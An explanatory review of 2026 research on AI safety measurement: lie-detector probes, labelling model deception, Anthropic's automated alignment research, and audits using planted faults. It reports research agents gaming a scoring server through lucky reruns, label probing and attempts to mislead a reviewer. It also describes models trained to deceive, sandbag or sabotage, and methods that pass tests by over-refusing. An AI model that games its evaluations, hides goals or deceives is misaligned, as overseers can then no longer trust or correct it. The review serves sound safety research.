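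Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The published method averages the scores within each ordinary answer, then finds the threshold that 1% of answers exceed. The code instead pooled the individual token scores from all the answers and took the 99th percentile. With the threshold corrected, the true-positive rate on a dataset of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

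Since the probe caught fewer lies at the corrected threshold, that threshold must have been higher, and the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. The correction leaves the AUC unchanged because the probe still ranks the answers in the same order. But raising an alarm requires choosing a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also warned that small choices, such as which layer to read, could greatly change how many lies the probe caught.

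### Instructed and spontaneous lies

When a prompt instructs a model to lie, the activations may reflect the instruction as well as the lie. A probe trained on such examples could learn to detect either. Testing it on more instructed lies can't show which one it learned, because the instruction and the lie still occur together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested their probe in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as one about insider trading. Many later tests combined instructed and uninstructed lies into a single score.

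In July 2026, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues separated instructed lies from uninstructed ones in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Each scenario gives the model a sensitive fact, and a user then asks a question that the fact bears on. Most of the deceptive answers came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive, but the models produced some without one. The team calculated a paired AUC, the chance that the detector scores a deceptive answer higher than the truthful answer to the same question. For instructed lies, the paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00.

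| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all lies together | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Spontaneous lies in the test | 271 of 2,979 | 122 of 2,928 |
| Paired AUC on spontaneous lies, probe trained on the model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Paired AUC on spontaneous lies, probe trained on an existing dataset | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Spontaneous lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

The overall score hid this because it averages over all the lies, and only about 4% of the larger model's lies were spontaneous. A detector that recognised every instructed lie and guessed on the rest would still have an AUC of 0.98. That score would be accurate for the test set, but the test set contains few of the lies that developers want to catch.

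Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues do not think the result is strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed are subtle. These lies mislead by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and some hardly mislead at all. In one scenario, an audit has found that explosives passed through a shipping system undetected, and a religious leader asks how safe the system is. The answer labelled deceptive reports the failure in almost the same words as the truthful one, and the detector gave the two nearly identical scores. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be labelling errors.

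Pooling can inflate a score even when the detector isn't a probe. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) warns that an AUC pooled over different prompts partly measures which prompt produced the answer. One of its monitoring scores had an AUC of 0.73 within two of the conditions and 0.79 when pooled over all conditions, including those that asked for falsehoods.

Luikham's comparison, from September 2026, is more encouraging about transfer. Luikham wrote scenarios that either instructed Llama-3.1-70B to deceive or only gave it a reason to, and had another language model label the spontaneous answers. Luikham then trained probes on each kind of lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest answers it correctly passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

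| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.98 |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.93 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.89 |

A score of 0.89 is far above chance, and the two kinds of lie seem to share something inside the model. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. But 0.89 was the best result among several ways of training the probe, and a developer with no labelled spontaneous lies would not know which one to pick. The probe trained on instructed lies also did poorly on the harder task of distinguishing fabrications, omissions and honest answers, correctly identifying only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous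 omissions.

Luikham offers two explanations for why probes trained on spontaneous lies transfer better. Spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the obvious ones. Or the noisier labels may have stopped the probe from relying on quirks of one setting. Both are guesses based on a single model. Luikham's scenarios and labelling method also differed from those of Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, and Luikham's filtering may have kept clearer lies, which could explain much of the gap between the two results. If further work confirms the asymmetry, even a small collection of spontaneous lies would be more useful for training than a large one of instructed lies.

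### Deciding what a model believes

Collecting spontaneous lies requires some way to recognise them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that the difficulty of recognising them is the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. A detector for it needs strategic lies as positive controls, but they think researchers do not yet have any they can label with confidence.

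Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex or a habit, or it can depend on what the deceiver thinks others will believe. A stick insect misleads predators through its body shape, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, whereas a poker player bluffs based on what they think the opponent will believe. To tell these apart in a language model, researchers have to change the circumstances and check whether the behaviour changes too. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a biased reviewer while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model wrote more critically about applicants from the disfavoured countries. That might be a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit of describing some nationalities harshly, and the summaries would look the same either way.

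Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about snapping to attention. These suggest that it was writing a character who lies, and an author who does that is not lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess who would write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real users.

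A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini admit otherwise. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop a MASK character. They infer that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false answer was honest.

Even a multiple-choice exam can produce bad labels. One common test asks questions about hazardous biology and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly when the request seems harmless. In an early version of this test, one model picked the wrong letter but was hardly deceptive, because it then told the user it had done so to disrupt their plan. Cooney and colleagues checked the test's answer key and estimate that about a third of the questions may have wrong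 or ambiguous answers. The results of their automated check differed from the key on 13% of samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

The underlying problem is how to infer what a model believes. Smith and colleagues say a system has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict its behaviour. An observer can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because its desires, such as for food or safety, are fairly predictable. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. In an ordinary conversation its only actions are its words, so there may be nothing to show which of two contradictory statements it believes.

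### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. One is to detect any statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Examples of such statements are much easier to produce, and a developer could question a suspect model and check its answers for falsehoods. But a falsehood detector misses deception that uses true statements. It also has the same difficulties with reflexes, role-play and changing beliefs, because identifying a knowing falsehood still depends on what the model believes.

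Another option is to take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before answering. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. But this method counts a lie as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent to mislead. A detector trained or tested on such labels might recognise only written plans to deceive, and nobody could tell this from its score. Future models may also plan a deception without writing it down, or write it in a form that people cannot read.

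Researchers can instead train a belief into a model and then train the model to deny it. This lets them control the facts, but they still have to show that the model adopted the belief rather than a habit of giving particular answers. The better the model hides the belief, the harder that is to show. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect what the model does as well as what it says.

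The fourth approach is to study deception that arises without any set-up, for example in agents that cheat on programming tasks. An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence than words alone, but natural behaviour has more competing explanations. In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in such settings. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites several high-profile incidents since then in which agents attempted to mislead people. Examples are therefore becoming less scarce, but researchers still have to establish the motive in each.

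The last option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope they generalise. Smith and colleagues concede that this might work, as training on easy cases has worked elsewhere in machine learning, but they object that showing that it does would require labelled examples of strategic deception. A developer would need that evidence before taking a costly step, such as halting a model's release, in response to a detector's alarm.

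### Tests on hidden beliefs

Two studies from 2026 tested detectors on beliefs that researchers had trained into models, and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of planted-fault models, which researchers train to have a known hidden flaw and also use to test safety audits. They found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

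So the team trained 13 new models. One type assumes that the user is a woman, reasons about this in its chain of thought, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that the belief was more than a stock reply, the team set unfamiliar tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender models built on one base model followed the trained belief in 60% of these tests, and those built on another did so in 78%. Models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

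Cooney and colleagues compared three detectors that use activations or the model's word probabilities. One used the design from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. For the other two, they trained a probe on the model's reply to the question "did you lie?" and a classifier on its replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

| | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
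|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The thresholds account for part of the fall. An AUC of 0.75 means the Goldowsky-Dill design still ranked trained lies above honest answers three times out of four, but a threshold set on ordinary text gave almost no benefit. The design also failed on this kind of lie when the model had not been trained to tell it. When the team merely prompted an ordinary model to hide a belief about the user's gender, the design's balanced accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline does seem to come from the training.

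A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. The comparison favoured this model because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the cases where the hidden belief was visible in the chain of thought. They acknowledge that the approach is circular, since proving that a model believes what it denies is itself a form of lie detection. Any test of this kind therefore contains only lies that some method can already detect.

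In October, *Telling FIBS* reported much better results on seven of Cooney and colleagues' types of model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tried to detect knowing falsehoods rather than intent, and trained on far more data (163,016 transcripts from 28 sources). In nearly all of them, the false statement contradicts something earlier in the same transcript, so labeling it doesn't require guessing what a particular model believes. One of their probes also reads many tokens and several layers at once.

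The researchers tested eight models, including one they trained themselves. The AUC for telling false denials of a hidden goal from true ones was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for the model that underperforms at maths. In the most convincing test, two models deny having the same goal, but only one has it. No monitor that reads only the text could separate the two, but the probe did so with an AUC of 0.995.

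These results are strong evidence against the claim that detectors trained on simple lies cannot generalise. But a much simpler baseline did about as well on the hidden goals. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The baseline's median AUC across the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The researchers also kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the chain of thought, so the test shares the circularity that Cooney and colleagues described.

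The labelling problem is most visible where the probes failed. The eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional company but behaves normally with customers on a free plan. Its probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers and only 2% of the same denials to free customers. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free customers. They interpret the maths result in a similar way, and have some evidence for this: the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. We can't tell from the low scores alone whether the probes missed lies or were right not to flag honest statements that had been labelled as lies.

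## Automated alignment research: a high score that did not carry over, and a later one that did

Lie detectors are hard to score because nobody can be sure what a model believes. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and a program can score some of its problems automatically. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two experiments on such problems. AI agents did the research and could try far more methods against a proxy than people could. In the first experiment, they reached a nearly perfect score, but one of their top methods brought no detectable gain on a production model. In the second, the best methods kept working on new tests and on somewhat larger models.

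### Weak-to-strong supervision

Training chatbots on people's judgements may stop working once models produce things people cannot judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to study the problem in advance, with a weak model in the role of the human supervisor and a stronger model as its student. The procedure has three steps:

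- Train a small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy (the weak performance).
- Let the small model label new examples, mistakes included, train the large model on those labels, and measure its accuracy (the weak-to-strong performance).
- Train the large model on correct labels instead, to find out how well it could have done (the strong ceiling).

A student that merely imitated its teacher would copy the mistakes too. The hope is that the large model already knows a lot about the task, so that even flawed labels can draw this knowledge out. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far that happens. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as

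PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Because the formula divides by the gap between teacher and ceiling, a narrow gap magnifies noise. One percentage point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 in this example, but would change it by 0.2 if the ceiling were 65%.

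Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model and typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Reinforcing GPT-4's own confident predictions during training raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

PGR is a proxy for success at supervising systems smarter than people, and Burns and colleagues describe two ways it could mislead. Today's models train on text that people wrote, which includes human-level work, but a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. A future model may also predict human errors very well, which would make it more likely to imitate its supervisor than a large model is to imitate a small one.

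### Nine agents and a score of 0.97

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving this problem to AI agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The gap between them was large, and each training run took less than two hours. The team built three tasks, each with one test on data similar to the training data and one out-of-distribution test on a different kind of data.

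| Task | Training data and familiar test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat replies is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Is this maths answer right? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Is this program right? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers spent seven days on the chat task, tuning four methods from earlier work, and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days. Each had its own workspace and was free to propose ideas, write code and train models, and they shared findings through a forum. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model costs, their best PGR was 0.97.

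The agents worked many more hours than the researchers, who could have worked at most 336 hours between them, even without sleep. The agents' score also depended on guidance from the team, which gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

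### From chat data to Claude Sonnet 4

The team next applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding, which the agents had not used in the search. The team could adjust settings but not add or remove components. The 0.97 method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the best human-tuned result for coding. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's answers before any training, which were much worse for code.

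Finally, they tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of chat preferences. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it was a different one, EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which is within noise.

EM Posterior corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better of two replies, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the model favors each reply. It also estimates how often the teacher mislabels each kind of example. The method then uses Bayes' rule to combine these preferences and error rates into a probability for each label. The student trains on these probabilities, and its predictions then help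 to correct the labels again.

Suppose the teacher picks reply B and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives reply A a 90% chance of being better, the combined chance that A is better is 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 79%, and the method picks A instead. If the strong model gives A only 55%, the combined chance is 34% and the method keeps the teacher's label. When the strong model's probabilities are close to 50%, the method does little more than ordinary training on the teacher's labels.

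This is roughly what happened with Claude Sonnet 4, whose preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the model knew, because they only had it choose between the letters A and B, without letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it gave to longer continuations. If they are right, the idea might still work in production with a better way of asking. But PGR on the Qwen models did not show that the method depended on how the model was asked.

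The team tried only one idea in production, and it was not the one that scored 0.97. That supports a narrower claim than the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, which went on to say that the results "vanished in production". A null result from one early trial cannot show whether PGR on small models is a poor guide in general.

### Shortcuts, lucky seeds and unlimited scoring

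The agents never had direct access to the correct labels. They could send predictions as often as they liked to a scoring server, which returned a PGR. Wen and colleagues found that the agents had exploited this setup in several ways, none of which the team had predicted.

Some agents found patterns in the data that let them infer the labels. For instance, the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and some language models wrote correct programs more often than others. Agents also ran the programs to see whether they worked. These are sensible ways to get correct labels, but they use neither the weak teacher nor the strong student's knowledge, so the resulting PGR does not measure weak-to-strong supervision.

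Other agents used best-of-n selection to exploit chance. They trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the highest scorer, and used it to train the next round of models. Agents also worked out some individual labels by changing their predictions and seeing how the score changed. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

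Researchers often use an out-of-distribution test to catch shortcuts, on the assumption that a pattern specific to one dataset will disappear in another. In maths and coding, the methods that used shortcuts also passed this test, probably because it changed the source or difficulty of the problems but not the way the team had turned them into a task. The most common answer can still be right on competition problems, and a model that writes better programs can do so on hard problems too. The out-of-distribution data also contributed to the score that the agents saw, which they could query without limit, so the data no longer served as a held-out test.

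Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the scoring. The team had also run the main search on chat data because the other two tasks were easier to exploit. The 0.94 on maths is further evidence that the best method was not just lucky, since a seed or label picked on chat data would not help on maths. Some of the 0.97 may still come from repeated scoring.

### Several benchmarks at once

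In the second experiment, published in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Every method had to train its target model in about 30 minutes on one processor.

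Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, much as in PGR. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%, so it scores lower than one that closes 40% of each. A method that makes no improvement on even one benchmark scores zero overall.

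The agents submitted trained models rather than predictions, and saw only the scores. A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code in advance and blocked any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden throughout. The table gives the best overall score in the search and what was new about the hidden test.

| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed | Hidden test |
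|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of the goal instead of pursuing the goal | 96% | Choices in text-based games |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | Tasks that use software tools |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | A new family of disguises |
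| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% | A different regulation |
| Power seeking | Doing harm or acting covertly to gain an advantage | 41% | Other games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries |
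| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pushback |

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested their choices with Petri, an auditing tool. In a Petri audit, one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation. They also kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

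How much this shows depends on how different the hidden tests were from those used in the search. Two hidden tests used another part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. By design, each hidden test also involved the same underlying mechanism as the search. For deception, all the tests concerned lies told under pressure, and a method that reduced those lies might do nothing about lies a model is prompted to tell.

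*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the August study on Anthropic's website, reports that scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Anthropic's summary of the study nevertheless says that the methods did not degrade the models' capabilities. The methods passed the study's capability check because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop was statistically clear, but drops in all ten methods are hard to attribute to chance.

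Cheating was rarer than in April, or at least less successful. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents had imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

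### One benchmark compared with several

Chen and colleagues repeated the search with one benchmark to test whether using several had made the methods general. On prompt injection, the resulting method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimised on. On two other benchmarks from the main search, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%.

However, fuller results charted by Chen and colleagues show that the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark from the main study. Anyone relying on that test alone would have concluded that the method generalizes. A single held-out test can therefore mislead in the same way as a single benchmark.

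The team ran a larger version on jailbreaks, with three groups of eight agents, each group optimising a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap on its group's benchmark, depending on the group. When the team tested the three winning methods on the other jailbreak measures, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. One measure rose while the others fell. The measures included the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

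That last measure matters because a model can pass a jailbreak test by refusing nearly everything. On one benchmark, the methods that the team rejected for excessive refusals closed 80% of the gap, while the methods it accepted closed 29%. On another, the figures were 95% and 43%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

The main search on jailbreaks used the same target model but combined one of these benchmarks with two sets of attacks from another. Its top method did improve results on the third benchmark, which the agents had never seen. This is the closest either study comes to a controlled comparison of one benchmark with several, though it covers only one failure in one model.

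### Higher scores and safer audits

Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods with higher benchmark scores did better in the audits. For two failures, they ranked the methods that had improved every benchmark and passed the capability check, then audited four from different points in the ranking. Lower audit scores indicate safer behavior.

| | Untrained | Bottom of ranking | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
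|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks distinguished poor methods from decent ones but were of little use for distinguishing middling methods from top-scoring ones. On deception, the top-scoring method was no safer than the middling one, and the lowest-scoring one was less safe than no training at all, even though it had slightly improved every benchmark score.

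Chen and colleagues offer three explanations, which the data cannot distinguish. The benchmarks may have stopped being informative once a method did reasonably well on them. The small models may already have been about as safe as 30 minutes of training could make them. Or safety may still have been improving, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure.

Another of their experiments points towards the first explanation. They reran the searches on sycophancy and power seeking but allowed only methods that a judge model found surprising. On sycophancy, the new winner closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% for the old one, but did worse in the audit and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, both winners closed 41%, but the new one was far safer in the audit. These are only two comparisons, but in both the benchmark score was a poor guide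 to which of the two winning methods was safer.

### Larger models and a production checkpoint

For larger models, Chen and colleagues dropped the public benchmarks and had the agents optimise the audit score itself, across ten failures at once. Twelve agents spent a week on an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. The average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger.

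The team rejected the highest-scoring submissions. On a scale where 100 means closing every gap, the best accepted method for the 32-billion-parameter model scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. The rejected method was safer on nine of the ten failures, but it refused too many harmless requests. So did all 12 rejected methods that outscored the winner on the 72-billion-parameter model, and the top four also made the model worse at simple arithmetic. Both winners only just passed the check on refusals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts that optimisation will sacrifice whatever the score leaves out, and here a check the researchers had added in advance limited the damage.

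The last test involved a production model. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

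This result is less independent than those on the small models, where Petri was a test that nobody had used to select a method. Here the agent optimised the Petri score, and the team reported success on that same score. The team did reject methods that made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested. But the 65% does not show how the model would behave in other settings, and the 72% comes from a model whose training had to address many more problems than these ten.

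Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. They did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which production models usually go through. Their capability checks covered only mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. Agents also cannot reduce a failure that is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

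*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) centers on that last problem. It argues that researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they work on proxies and may misjudge what the results imply. Such errors could go unnoticed and lead a developer to release a misaligned system. Both Anthropic studies avoided the hardest version of this problem by choosing tasks that could be scored automatically.

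### Comparing April with August

The agents optimised one dataset in the April study and several benchmarks in the August study. Much else also changed between them, so this difference may not explain why April's method failed in production and August's methods carried over.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Learn from a weak teacher's labels | Reduce a specific bad behaviour |
| Agents | Nine, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Five per failure, on Claude Opus 4.8 |
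| Agents submitted | Predictions | Trained models |
| Score in the search | PGR on one chat task | Geometric mean of three to five benchmarks |
| Larger model | From 4 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4 | From 2–7 billion parameters to 4–14 billion |
| Successful if | It improved production training | It beat the untrained model |

The last two rows matter most. August's methods had to work on open models a few times larger and trained in much the same way, while April's had to work on a commercial model with different data and training software. August's production result does not show that a method can carry over from a small model to a production one, because the agent searched directly on the production checkpoint. A method that August's agents discovered on a 2-billion-parameter model might also have failed on Claude Sonnet 4.

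The April study's methods also carried over in part. The best one worked on both new tasks, although it came from a search on a single chat task. Both studies therefore found methods that still worked after a moderate change in conditions, but only the April study tested whether a method would work after a drastic one.

The main evidence for optimising several benchmarks comes from the August study's single-benchmark experiments, which changed little else. They support using several benchmarks to find methods that work on related tests. Neither study scored the weak-to-strong task on several datasets and then tested the best-scoring method in production, so neither shows whether this would have prevented April's disappointing result. If the problem was how the team asked Claude Sonnet 4 for its preferences, more datasets for the Qwen models might not have revealed it.

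## Alignment audits that passed models later seen to misbehave

An alignment audit, like the ones Chen and colleagues ran with Petri, is a systematic search for bad tendencies in a model, such as sycophancy, hidden goals or a willingness to sabotage its developer. Developers audit a model before release because they can't yet observe the target, its behaviour in real use. Anthropic's audits have found faults that researchers planted, but gave no warning of serious misbehaviour that came to light in 2026.

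### Planted faults as positive controls

When an audit finds nothing, either the model is sound or the audit is weak. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to tell which. One team builds a model with a deliberate fault as a positive control, and other teams audit it without knowing what the fault is. In the paper's test, the model was trained to pursue reward hacking as an objective, then trained further to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found it.

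People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used AI agents instead. A single agent solved the same game in 13% of runs, and pooling findings from many parallel agents raised this to 42%. Both figures may be unrepresentative because the team also used the game to develop the agent. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

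In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign versions as negative controls. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to judge them and identified all five correctly.

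The automated part of the audit would have caught only one saboteur. Petri usually flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost in its average scores and overall summary because all five models misbehaved in various minor ways. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide their sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues left it to later work to test a saboteur that behaves well whenever it detects an audit.

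### Auditing tools on their own and in an agent's hands

One planted fault can't show which auditing tools work best in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted faults from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They trained each model to show one of 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

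Running the agent to test every small design choice would have cost too much, so the team tuned its tools on two cheaper tests. In one, a language model received all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses. In the other, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in standalone tests often failed to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The table gives the agent's success rate with selected tools. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer for it, and user sampling means making the model write the user's side of a conversation.

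| Tool added to ordinary chat | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with automatically varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with automatically varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatically varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

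The gap exists partly because agents used the tools poorly and partly because tools can distract them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found.

Honesty steering is the clearest case of a misleading proxy. The team chose the steering strength partly by how often the output gave the judge strong evidence, yet the tool lowered the agent's success by 13 points. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent had to investigate these false confessions, while a judge who knows the real fault can ignore them.

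Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. The agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without. With each of three other tools, it detected the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Another model had learned to invent solutions to programming tests. The autoencoder revealed concepts about programming problems in that model, but the agent never worked out what they meant.

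Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. They also found the quick tests necessary, because the raw output of tools that read activations was too long and noisy for an agent to use. The tests could not show whether a better tool would lead to a better audit.

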